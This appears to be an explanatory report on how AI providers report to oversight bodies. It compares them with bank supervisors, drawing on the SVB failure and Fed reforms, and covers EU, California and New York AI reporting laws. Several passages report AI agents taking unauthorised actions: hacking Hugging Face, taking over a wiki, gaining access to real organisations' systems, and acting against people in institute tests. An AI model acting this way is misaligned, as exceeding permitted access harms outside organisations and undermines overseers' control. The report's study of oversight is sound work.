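# Reporting and Accountability Between AI Providers and Independent Oversight Bodies

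## Who reports to whom, and what accountability requires

Companies that develop advanced AI models send reports to government offices, let public institutes test their models, and in 2026 began to admit private evaluators to work alongside their own staff. These arrangements differ widely in legal force, but all of them respond to the fact that the company knows far more about its models than the people whose job is to judge it. A provider (called a "developer" in some American laws) is a company that develops a model and either makes it available to others or uses it internally. An oversight body is a public authority or private evaluator that receives the provider's account, questions it and judges it.

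### What providers know and outsiders do not

Engineers at a provider work with a model for months before anyone outside the company can use it. They monitor its training and handle intermediate versions that customers will never use. They know which safety tests the model failed and what they changed before it passed. They also see how it behaves inside the company, where staff may use it to write code or run research before its release. An outsider usually gets the finished model, through the same interface as a paying customer, and the documents the provider has decided to publish.

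*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, concluded that the companies building the most capable models hold "the most holistic information" about what those models can do and what risks they carry. It cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on how much they disclose. The average score was 34% for training data, 31% for measures against risk and 15% for a model's effects once people use it. These scores rely on what developers reported about themselves, and they predate the disclosure laws in California and New York.

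This kind of gap does the most harm when the better-informed side has a reason to keep quiet. Bommasani and colleagues give an example from the oil industry, where ExxonMobil researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. They conclude from this case and from the tobacco industry that disclosure needs independent verification, because companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence exists.

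The comparison only partly fits AI, because the oil companies withheld what they knew, whereas a provider may not yet understand its own model. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating computer systems themselves) in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. An oversight body that relies on a provider's reports will therefore miss both what the provider conceals and what it has failed to notice.

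### Explaining, answering and facing consequences

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can then question the actor, both about gaps in the information and about the conduct itself. Finally, the forum judges the conduct, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the everyday one, which is often just general praise for openness or good management, so people can use it to check whether accountability exists in a given case.

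With AI, the provider is the actor and the oversight body is the forum. A press release is not enough for the first step, because the provider must owe its explanation to someone in particular and cannot just say whatever it likes. The second step requires a forum that knows enough to ask good questions and has enough standing to get answers.

Scholars have disputed whether the third step belongs in the definition, and some would stop at reporting and debate. Bovens sided with those who insist on possible sanctions, because the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody uses them, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He preferred the looser word "consequences", which includes fines, vetoes, forced resignations and damaging publicity. The forum need not impose them itself. Ombudsmen and public audit offices expose mismanagement but usually cannot order anyone to fix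 it. Instead, parliament presses the minister, who presses the agency. Many of the bodies that examine AI providers are in the same position, so what they achieve depends on whether someone with power acts on their findings.

Accountability requires consequences, but how serious they must be is debatable. If bad publicity counts, a private evaluator that can question a provider and publish a harsh verdict already holds it to account, though weakly. Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that a record of who decided what provides only "answerability", whereas accountability requires that the explanation can lead to correction, remedy or sanction. This stricter definition seems better for AI, because publicity hurts a provider only if customers, investors or legislators react to it.

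Bovens was also writing about officials and public bodies in the European Union, who owe explanations because they exercise public power. A private company has to explain itself only if a law, a contract or its own promise requires it. Bovens's framework allows for such promises, since it counts voluntary audits as a self-imposed obligation, but a company can withdraw an obligation it imposed on itself.

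Transparency does not by itself make a provider accountable. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes hundreds of pages of model cards, which describe a model and its test results, and risk reports, in which the company argues from evidence how dangerous its models are at a given time. A reader who suspects that the company left out an unfavourable test can ask about it, but publication alone does not oblige the company to reply or anyone to reach a verdict. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in an essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability because openness does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine what is disclosed.

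Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that each frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. This would bring reporting closer to accountability, because someone independent would question and judge what the developer reports. Whether a bad review had consequences would still depend on who read it and what they could do about it.

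In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models and invited six weeks of public comment, which let outsiders influence a future rule. Bovens classes this kind of consultation as participation rather than accountability, because accountability requires an actor to justify what it has already done.

### Statute, government agreement and contract

An oversight body's powers depend first on where its authority comes from. A legislature can create that authority by statute, a government institute can negotiate access with companies that are free to refuse, or a private evaluator can sign a contract with the provider it will examine.

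| Oversight body | Source of authority | What it can demand | Can it compel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | Statute (EU AI Act) | Documents, answers to questions, and access to models for evaluation | Yes; the Commission can impose fines |
| Office within New York's Department of Financial Services | Statute (RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027) | Filings and incident reports from large developers | Yes, for what the statute lists; the attorney general can sue |
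| California's Office of Emergency Services | Statute (SB 53) | Incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments | Yes, for what the statute lists; the attorney general can sue |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Voluntary agreements with providers | Nothing by right; it tests models that providers share | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements with providers | Nothing by right; it tests models that providers share | No |
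| METR, Apollo Research, Transluce | Contract with the provider | The access and information that the contract grants | Only by enforcing the contract |

Some laws give oversight bodies more authority than others. California's office mostly receives what the law requires providers to send, and a separate official, the attorney general, goes to court if they fail to send it. The EU AI Office can carry out more of Bovens's second step, because it can question a provider and evaluate the model itself.

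Few jurisdictions have powers like the EU's. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions it found are in binding law. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on its findings, and no jurisdiction outside the EU placed a binding evaluation duty on model developers. This suggests that countries without frontier developers have mostly built bodies that can only observe. The sample leaves out the United States and China, where most frontier developers are, so it provides little evidence about oversight in the companies' home countries.

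The American and British institutes belong to government but lack a regulator's powers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the US Department of Commerce, and the AI Security Institute is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both need the provider's consent to access unreleased models. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the British institute reported nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. An institute that finds such events can tell the provider, ministers and the public, but it cannot order the provider to change the model.

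The private evaluators in the table do related technical work. METR, a nonprofit, measures how much AI agents can do on their own; Apollo Research looks for models that deceive the people supervising them; Transluce builds tools for examining model behaviour. A contract can give such a group more access than a statute does. Contracts give the most access to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the provider with access to internal systems and staff. But the provider being evaluated also negotiates the terms, including how much access evaluators get, what they may publish and when the arrangement ends.

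A further problem with basing regulation on private assessors is that few such organisations exist and nobody has settled the standards they should apply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of an OpenAI governance proposal, found that the company had worked out preemption (federal law overriding state law) in far more detail than the assessor institutions, measurement methods and risk thresholds. The review concluded that most of what the scheme needs to function does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to do much of the work of building it.

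### Four kinds of independence

Legal authority is neither necessary nor sufficient for an oversight body to judge freely. Engineers have long treated independence as having several parts. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how NASA assigns the checking of software that could endanger astronauts' lives to a separate team with its own managers and budget, on the reasoning that no one of these separations is enough. For AI oversight, it helps to distinguish financial, organisational, informational and political independence.

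An overseer's financial independence depends on who pays it and whether the payer can stop, while its organisational independence depends on who appoints, directs and dismisses its staff. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had its own partners and managers outside the energy company Enron, but the millions it earned from Enron undercut that separation. It approved Enron's accounts before both firms collapsed.

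A body has informational independence if it can obtain facts that the provider has not selected for it. Public regulators often lack this even when they take no money from the firms they oversee. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX. The US aviation regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. The problem is worse in AI because the records of training and internal use are on the provider's own computers. The EU AI Office does not answer to any provider, but it must get much of its information from them. Embedded evaluators, by contrast, can inspect internal systems directly, but the company may be able to end their contract. Working closely with a firm also raises the risk of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the firm's interests.

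Political independence protects a body from the current government, which might redirect it, cut its budget or suppress an awkward finding. The American and British institutes both began with "safety" in their names, and both governments removed the word in 2025 as their priorities shifted. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that governments also depend on the companies they regulate for their own operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes. A nonprofit with charitable funding may feel less of this pressure than an institute inside a ministry, but it can compel only what its contract allows.

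### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers later found OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode, in which its agents took over a German programming wiki. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests, which nobody outside the company could have done, and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress in AI capabilities and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment.

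The US government chose a voluntary course. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) described the accord as "morally binding" and as leaving room for federal legislation later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms less generously as an instruction to "police yourselves". By November, Amodei had reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and had proposed a law based partly on risk assessment, auditing and such evaluators.

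Amodei had cited banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside banks alongside the employees. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar David Karpf (2026) objected that bank regulators have an effect only because they are backed by serious government penalties, and that METR has no such backing. Rosenbacke and colleagues agree that evaluators lack the necessary powers but defend starting with a contract. They point to the New York clearing house, whose members agreed to let it inspect them at a time when the country had no central bank, and note that such examinations later became a statutory task. The precedent also partly supports Karpf, because the clearing house could suspend or expel a bank that failed its examination, while Rosenbacke and colleagues found no AI company that had yet said who outside it could stop anything.

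## How bank supervisors collect and use information

Amodei was thinking of the examiners who work inside banks when he cited banking as a precedent. Supervisors also receive standardized reports, stress-test data and incident notices, and can order a bank to fix the problems they find. American banks have answered to federal examiners since 1863. Three federal agencies now share the work with state authorities: the Federal Reserve (the central bank, or "the Fed"), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises a little over a hundred of the most important banks, and national authorities supervise the rest. These agencies have had time to learn where their methods fail, though the methods may not suit AI.

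### What banks file and who reads it

| Channel | Who provides it, and how often | Main readers | What it can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call Report (US) | Every FDIC-insured bank, quarterly | Regulators and the public | Limits on a weak bank; an earlier examination |
| COREP and FINREP (EU) | Banks, mostly quarterly; some liquidity figures monthly | National authorities, the ECB, the European Banking Authority | A higher capital requirement |
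| Stress-test data (US) | Banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets; monthly, quarterly and yearly | The Fed | A larger capital buffer |
| Examination | Every bank, usually every 12 to 18 months; continuously at the largest | Examiners | Findings, ratings, enforcement |
| Cyber incident notice | Any bank, within hours or days of a serious incident | The bank's main regulator | Urgent contact; warnings to other banks |
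| Suspicious activity report | Any bank, usually within 30 days of noticing | Financial intelligence units and police | Criminal investigations |
| Pillar 3 disclosure | Mainly large banks, quarterly to yearly | Investors and other banks | Higher or lower funding costs |

All banks use the same definitions to report their assets, debts, income and bad loans in the Call Report, so supervisors can compare thousands of banks by computer and send examiners to the outliers. The reported figures can also trigger mandatory action. Under a law Congress passed in 1991, a bank whose capital falls below set ratios must submit a plan to restore it and faces limits on growth and dividends. Once its tangible equity drops to 2% of its assets, regulators must normally take it over within 90 days.

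The EU has two main sets of returns. COREP ("common reporting") covers capital, large exposures and liquidity, while FINREP ("financial reporting") covers the balance sheet and profits. The European Banking Authority designs the templates, and banks send the figures to their national authorities, which pass them on. The ECB uses the figures in a yearly review, in which it sets an additional capital requirement for each bank it supervises. Anyone can download an American bank's Call Report, whereas European returns stay confidential apart from selected figures that the authorities publish.

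Standard returns work best for risks that their designers anticipated. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology companies and their investors, failed in March 2023. As the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review explains, SVB depended on large, uninsured accounts whose owners could withdraw their money quickly. Yet before the failure its funding seemed stable by one common measure, the ratio of core deposits to total assets. Core deposits exclude large time deposits and money from brokers.

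For stress tests, large American banks send the Fed records of individual loans and securities, which the Fed runs through its own models of a severe recession. The capital a bank would lose in that scenario normally determines how much extra capital it must hold. The Fed publishes each bank's results but not the data behind them. In the EU-wide test, held every two years, banks make their own projections using a common method, and supervisors challenge figures that look too optimistic.

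Examiners can get information that reporting forms don't cover, because the law gives them access to a bank's books and staff. At large banks, they also meet managers every week, month or quarter and read the bank's internal reports, a practice the Federal Reserve calls continuous monitoring. The OCC has long kept examiners in offices inside the largest national banks. The ECB assigns each major bank a joint team of ECB and national staff, and sends separate teams for on-site inspections.

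Cyberattacks need faster reporting. Since 2022, American banks have had to notify their main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious incident has occurred. The rule requires only this early warning, which can be a phone call or an email. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires a first notice within four hours of the bank classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the bank becomes aware of it. The bank must then submit a fuller report within 72 hours and, about a month later, a final one that explains the cause.

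Suspicious activity reports concern a bank's customers rather than the bank itself. An American bank that suspects money laundering or fraud reports it to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury. The law protects the bank from lawsuits over the report and forbids it from telling the customer about the report. Police and prosecutors search the reports for leads, while bank supervisors mostly check that the bank has a working system for spotting suspicious transactions.

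Public disclosure relies on people outside government to act on what banks report. The Basel Committee, through which supervisors from major economies agree on common standards, built its framework on three "pillars": minimum capital, review by supervisors and disclosure to the market. Under the third, banks publish tables on their capital, risks and liquidity. In theory, investors will charge a risky bank more for its funding, which gives the bank a reason to be careful.

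### From a finding to an enforcement action

An examination usually ends in a confidential letter. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* (June 2026) sets out the steps that can follow. If examiners find a deficiency that threatens the bank's safety or breaks the law, they typically issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA). For a more serious deficiency that the bank must correct as a priority, they issue a "matter requiring immediate attention" (MRIA). Each describes the problem and what the bank would look like once the problem was fixed. Examiners note lesser shortcomings as observations, which the bank does not have to act on. At the end of 2025, the eight American banks that regulators class as globally systemically important had a total of 121 open MRAs and MRIAs.

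Supervisors also rate each bank. Under the CAMELS system, they score its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk on a scale from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). They rate the parent companies of large banks separately on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. A poor rating can limit a bank's ability to expand. If problems persist, supervisors can negotiate a memorandum of understanding, an informal and unpublished agreement on what the bank will fix. They can also issue a formal order, which they normally have to publish and can enforce with fines.

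One finding at SVB went through several of these stages. In August 2021 examiners began reviewing how the bank managed liquidity, its ability to pay depositors when they ask for their money. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, another part of the 2023 review, the examiners sent the bank six findings on 2 November. In one MRA, they criticised the bank's internal stress test, a simulation of how much money customers would withdraw in a crisis. They found that the main scenario was too mild and that the assumptions about depositors came from banks that were not comparable.

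SVB built a new test, and by mid-2022 it showed that the bank would run short of cash. At the end of August the shortfall over 30 days was about $18 billion. Since 1 July a Fed regulation had required SVB to hold enough liquid assets to cover those 30 days. Supervisors nevertheless accepted the bank's description of the gap as "operational", and in August they told the bank its liquidity was sufficient. The review concluded that they should have issued an MRIA ordering the bank to raise more liquidity. In October SVB's managers changed some of the test's assumptions, which reduced the modelled need by about $13 billion without adding any cash. Supervisors knew about the change and planned to examine it in 2023.

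Enforcement was slower still. In August 2022 supervisors rated SVB's governance and controls as deficient, which under the rules of the time created a presumption that they would take informal enforcement action. They began drafting a memorandum of understanding that would also have covered the liquidity findings. The draft went back and forth between federal and state offices for more than seven months, partly because staff wondered whether upcoming examinations would give them more to include. SVB failed before they delivered it. By then a separate team had reached the preliminary view that the stress test was still inadequate, sixteen months after the original finding.

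### Why supervisors did not act in time

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion the day after. Together these sums were about 85% of the bank's deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

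SVB had 31 open safety findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. The high count is only partial evidence that supervisors knew what was wrong, because more than a dozen of the findings concerned technology, data or information security. Only one concerned the risk from changing interest rates, which had caused the losses on SVB's securities, and supervisors did not issue it until November 2022.

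Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had exceeded its own long-term limits for interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. Examiners saw the breaches in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but either left their concerns out of the formal findings or raised them as advisories and verbal observations. A single examiner had two to three weeks to cover interest-rate risk, sometimes along with liquidity and the bank's models. In March 2022 SVB began to remove the hedges that protected it against rising rates, and in April it made the risk look smaller by assuming that deposits would stay longer. Supervisors had postponed a full examination of interest-rate risk until the third quarter of 2023.

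Supervisors underestimated the interest-rate risk and moved too slowly on the governance and liquidity problems they had identified. The Federal Reserve found several reasons for the delay.

SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and in February 2021 it moved from the Fed's programme for regional banks to the one for large banks. The new team soon found serious weaknesses and considered rating governance as deficient that autumn. But the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months earlier, and staff decided they did not yet have enough support for a downgrade. They downgraded the bank in August 2022, for the first time since 2017.

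Decisions also needed wide agreement. The San Francisco Fed had formal authority to change ratings, but in practice it sought the consent of staff at the Fed's Board in Washington. The same Board staff graded San Francisco's work, so San Francisco had a reason to defer to them. These grades did not reveal the problem. Federal Reserve records show that Board staff rated San Francisco's supervision of regional and large banks "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2019 to 2022.

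Staff told the reviewers that leaders had pressed them since 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before criticising one, although this was not written policy. In 2021, staff warned SVB to expect a memorandum of understanding about its information technology, then dropped it because they felt that policymakers would not pursue it. Supervisory resources also shrank, with scheduled hours at SVB falling by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, although the pandemic explains part of the decline.

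These explanations come from the Fed's judgement of its own work in hindsight, and others have disputed them. The Fed's inspector general, an internal watchdog, published a separate review in September 2023. Davis Polk's *Silicon Valley Bank failure*, a law firm's analysis, notes that this second review was more critical of supervisory staff. The inspector general did not blame a less assertive culture for their failures, and blamed looser rules for lighter supervision only while SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

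A third account appeared in September 2026, when Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced the first results of an outside review she had commissioned. Supervisors had known about SVB's major vulnerabilities at least nine months before it failed, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026). Bowman cited the review in support of changes to how supervisors report, according to Campbell's *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report* (2026). The review adds little new evidence so far. Campbell's *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (2026) describes the first results as an assessment of what three earlier government reviews had concluded.

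### What confidentiality protects and hides

Depositors and shareholders knew almost nothing about this before SVB failed. Examination reports, ratings, findings and the letters about them are confidential supervisory information. In the United States, this information belongs to the regulator even when the bank holds a copy. A bank needs permission to publish its rating, even a good one.

Secrecy has two main purposes. It encourages managers to speak more openly to examiners, because competitors, journalists and opposing lawyers cannot read what they say. It also avoids the risk that a published low rating would start a run on a bank that supervisors still hope to repair. The second purpose is particularly important in banking, because a bank can fail simply because people fear it will.

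Because supervisors' findings are confidential, outsiders cannot correct for what supervisors miss or put off. An investor reading SVB's public filings in late 2022 could see losses on its securities, but not that supervisors had judged its risk management ineffective or how long they were taking to act. In Bovens's terms, confidentiality helps the bank explain itself to its supervisor, but makes it harder for anyone to hold the supervisor to account. The Fed released its files on SVB only after the bank had failed. When supervisors quietly fix a bank's problems, the records normally stay confidential, so the public learns far more about failures than about successes.

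Regulators publish some information. The Fed reports how many findings are open and what share of banks it rates as satisfactory, and the FDIC reports how many "problem banks" exist without naming them. The ECB goes further by publishing the additional capital requirement it sets for most of the banks it supervises directly. Investors can infer something about the supervisor's judgement of each bank from this figure, while the examination records stay private.

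### Evidence that supervision reduces risk

A single bank failure cannot show whether supervision works in general, and simple comparisons between banks mislead because supervisors spend the most time on the riskiest ones. To avoid this problem, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared similar banks in different Federal Reserve districts in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020). The Fed's records of staff time showed that the largest banks in each of its twelve districts receive extra attention, even after allowing for their size, complexity and risk. A bank can therefore receive more attention than a very similar bank in another district because it ranks higher in its own.

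The three economists compared matched banks in this position. Those that ranked near the top of their district held less risky loans, had less volatile results and were less affected when the industry was in trouble. They did not grow more slowly or earn less. This is good evidence that extra attention from supervisors reduces risk at little cost to the bank. However, the study compares more supervision with less, so it cannot show what would happen with none. It also cannot show which of the supervisors' activities reduced risk.

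*Inconsistent Regulators*, by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014), tested whether it matters who supervises a bank. It compared federal and state examiners, who take turns at many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so the examiners change while the bank and the regulations stay the same. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading more often. States with more lenient examiners also had higher bank failure rates, though other differences between states could have contributed.

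The banks reported worse loan quality, higher capital ratios and lower profits under federal supervision. The figures in a standard return therefore depend partly on how strictly examiners check them, even when the definitions do not change.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The Fed has since announced broad changes to how it supervises banks, in a memo to staff dated 29 October, *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025). The memo's main instruction, as summarised in the Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026), is that examiners should concentrate on significant threats to a bank's safety and give less priority to faults in procedures or documents.

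*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced this memo in April 2026 and set more exact tests. Staff could issue an MRA or MRIA over a threat to a bank's safety only if the problem would create "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's finances, or had already done significant harm. Enforcement action over an unsafe practice required an "abnormal" probability of "abnormal" harm, and the new memo defined "abnormal" as substantially higher than normal or significant. Senior officials could grant exceptions.

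The April memo also changed how examiners follow up. They generally had to rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that it had fixed a problem, unless they had judged the auditors ineffective. They had to close a finding promptly once the bank had corrected the problem, without waiting to see whether the correction lasted, and issue a new finding if it did not. A bank that discovered a problem itself and promptly started to fix it would usually receive an observation instead of an MRA or MRIA. This gives banks a reason to look for their own faults and admit them, but it also lets them avoid a binding order by reporting a problem just before examiners find it. The Federal Reserve's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), issued on 24 September, added guidance on issues that earlier versions had not addressed.

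The Federal Reserve reports that in February 2026 it began reviewing all open safety findings against the new principles, closing some and downgrading others to observations. It also cut back its "horizontal" reviews, which examine the same subject at many banks at once. A revised rating system raised the share of large banks that count as "well managed" by changing the definition, so the increase does not show that the banks improved. Other agencies have moved in the same direction. Simpson Thacher's *Fed Issues New Principles to Significantly Shift Bank Supervisory Priorities* (2025) connects the Fed's first memo to a similar proposal by the OCC and FDIC in October 2025.

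Supporters of the changes cite SVB. Bowman, in *Modernizing financial regulation*, notes that the bank had dozens of open findings when it failed and concludes that "more findings do not equal better supervision". The list of findings partly supports this view, since supervisors had written far more about technology than about the interest-rate risk that led to the losses. With fewer minor issues to follow up, they might have examined that risk sooner. Banks also benefit because examiners must describe each problem in language an ordinary employee can understand. The Financial Services Forum, a trade group for the largest American banks, welcomed the principles.

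Critics fear that examiners will now act too late. Orrick's *Fed issues new supervisory principles* (2025) reports that Michael Barr, a Fed governor who was vice chair for supervision when SVB failed, cautioned against narrowing oversight. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine judged in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) that the April version on balance favours the banks in both procedure and substance.

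SVB's failure also supports the critics. The 2023 review found that pressure to gather more proof had slowed supervisors down, and the April 2026 memo put a higher standard of proof in writing. In August 2022, seven months before the bank failed, supervisors rated its governance as deficient but agreed that its safety did not appear to be under threat. Under the memo's test, that judgement would probably have ruled out enforcement action over governance. The liquidity shortfall might have passed the test, because the memo treats a large and rapid outflow of cash as significant harm, but supervisors would first have had to stop calling the shortfall operational. The team that finally judged the bank's stress test inadequate was conducting a horizontal review, a kind of examination the Fed now uses less.

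Research by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser also gives some reason for concern, because it linked more supervision to less risk and found no loss of growth. It does not settle the dispute, because it measured the hours supervisors spent, not the number of findings they issued. Supervisors could issue fewer findings and still spend more time on the largest risks, which Bowman says is the purpose of the reforms.

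*Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported in October that the Fed was reorganising supervision into five regions, with one regional leader in charge. This could shorten the search for consensus that delayed decisions about SVB. The Fed also plans to raise the size at which tougher standards apply. A similar change in 2018, which raised the threshold for the Fed's large-bank programme from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, delayed stricter supervision of SVB by at least three years.

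## Regular reports that AI providers must file

AI reporting laws also use size thresholds to decide which companies face the strictest rules, but these thresholds are based mainly on the computing power used to develop a model rather than on a firm's assets. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require large providers to report on a schedule or when they release a model. The filings are mostly prose in which providers describe their risks and precautions in their own terms, unlike bank returns, which are mostly figures with fixed definitions.

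### The European Union

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but models already on the EU market by then have until August 2027 to comply. A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks competently. A company that offers one in the EU must normally keep technical documentation of how it built and tested the model, and the AI Office can request this documentation. The company must also tell businesses that build on the model what the model can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

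Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The provider must also test the model, assess its systemic risks and reduce them.

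The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission approved in 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while the others must convince the AI Office another way. Most large American providers signed at least the chapter on safety and security, but Meta publicly refused in July 2025.

Under that chapter, a provider writes a safety framework that explains how it will assess severe risks, which results would make it act and who is responsible. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to send the framework to the AI Office. For each model, it also writes a model report with the test results, the safeguards and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The provider should send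 this report to the AI Office by the day of release, but it can get up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version. For its most capable models, the provider normally updates the report at least every six months.

The AI Office receives both documents in full, except for anything national security law forbids the provider to share. The Office's staff must protect trade secrets. Signatories publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive details.

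### California

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most of the reporting duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

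These thresholds are easy to apply, but they don't measure danger directly. According to the findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose significant catastrophic risks and require another law. Better training methods could make this happen sooner, because they let a company build an equally capable model with less computing power.

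A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website. The framework explains how the company identifies and addresses dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. The company must review it every year, and publish and justify any major change within 30 days. It must also follow the framework, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't, so promises that used to be voluntary now have legal force. However, the law does not set how cautious the framework must be, so a company can lower its legal risk by promising less.

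A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on or before the day it releases a new model. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller ones need to give only basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses, so they can comply without writing anything about whether the model is dangerous. Many companies already publish model cards, also called system cards, and these count as transparency reports if they contain the required information.

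Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

In these documents, "catastrophic risk" covers only a single incident in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes harms that build up over many small incidents.

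A developer may remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes, along with details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full version for five years. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California requires developers to publish their frameworks, while the EU requires them to disclose theirs to regulators. More people can therefore read a Californian framework, but the state's own office has no automatic right to the full text and may see only the redacted public version.

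### New York

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended one in March 2026. The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's thresholds and has nearly the same rules for frameworks, transparency reports and redactions, but it gives the overseer more power.

A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services before it develops, releases or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and major owners, and three people officials can contact. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. Davis Polk notes that California has no such requirement. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*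 (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), opened its registration portal on 10 November.

Registered companies share the cost of running the office. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, also gets its funding from fees on the banks it supervises. This arrangement could weaken the office's independence, but less than a private contract would, because a company that dislikes the office's conclusions still has to pay.

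Large developers must send DIGIT the same quarterly summaries of internal risk that they send California, but in New York they can use a different schedule only if DIGIT agrees. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* advises companies to consider asking for less frequent summaries, so DIGIT may soon have to decide on such requests.

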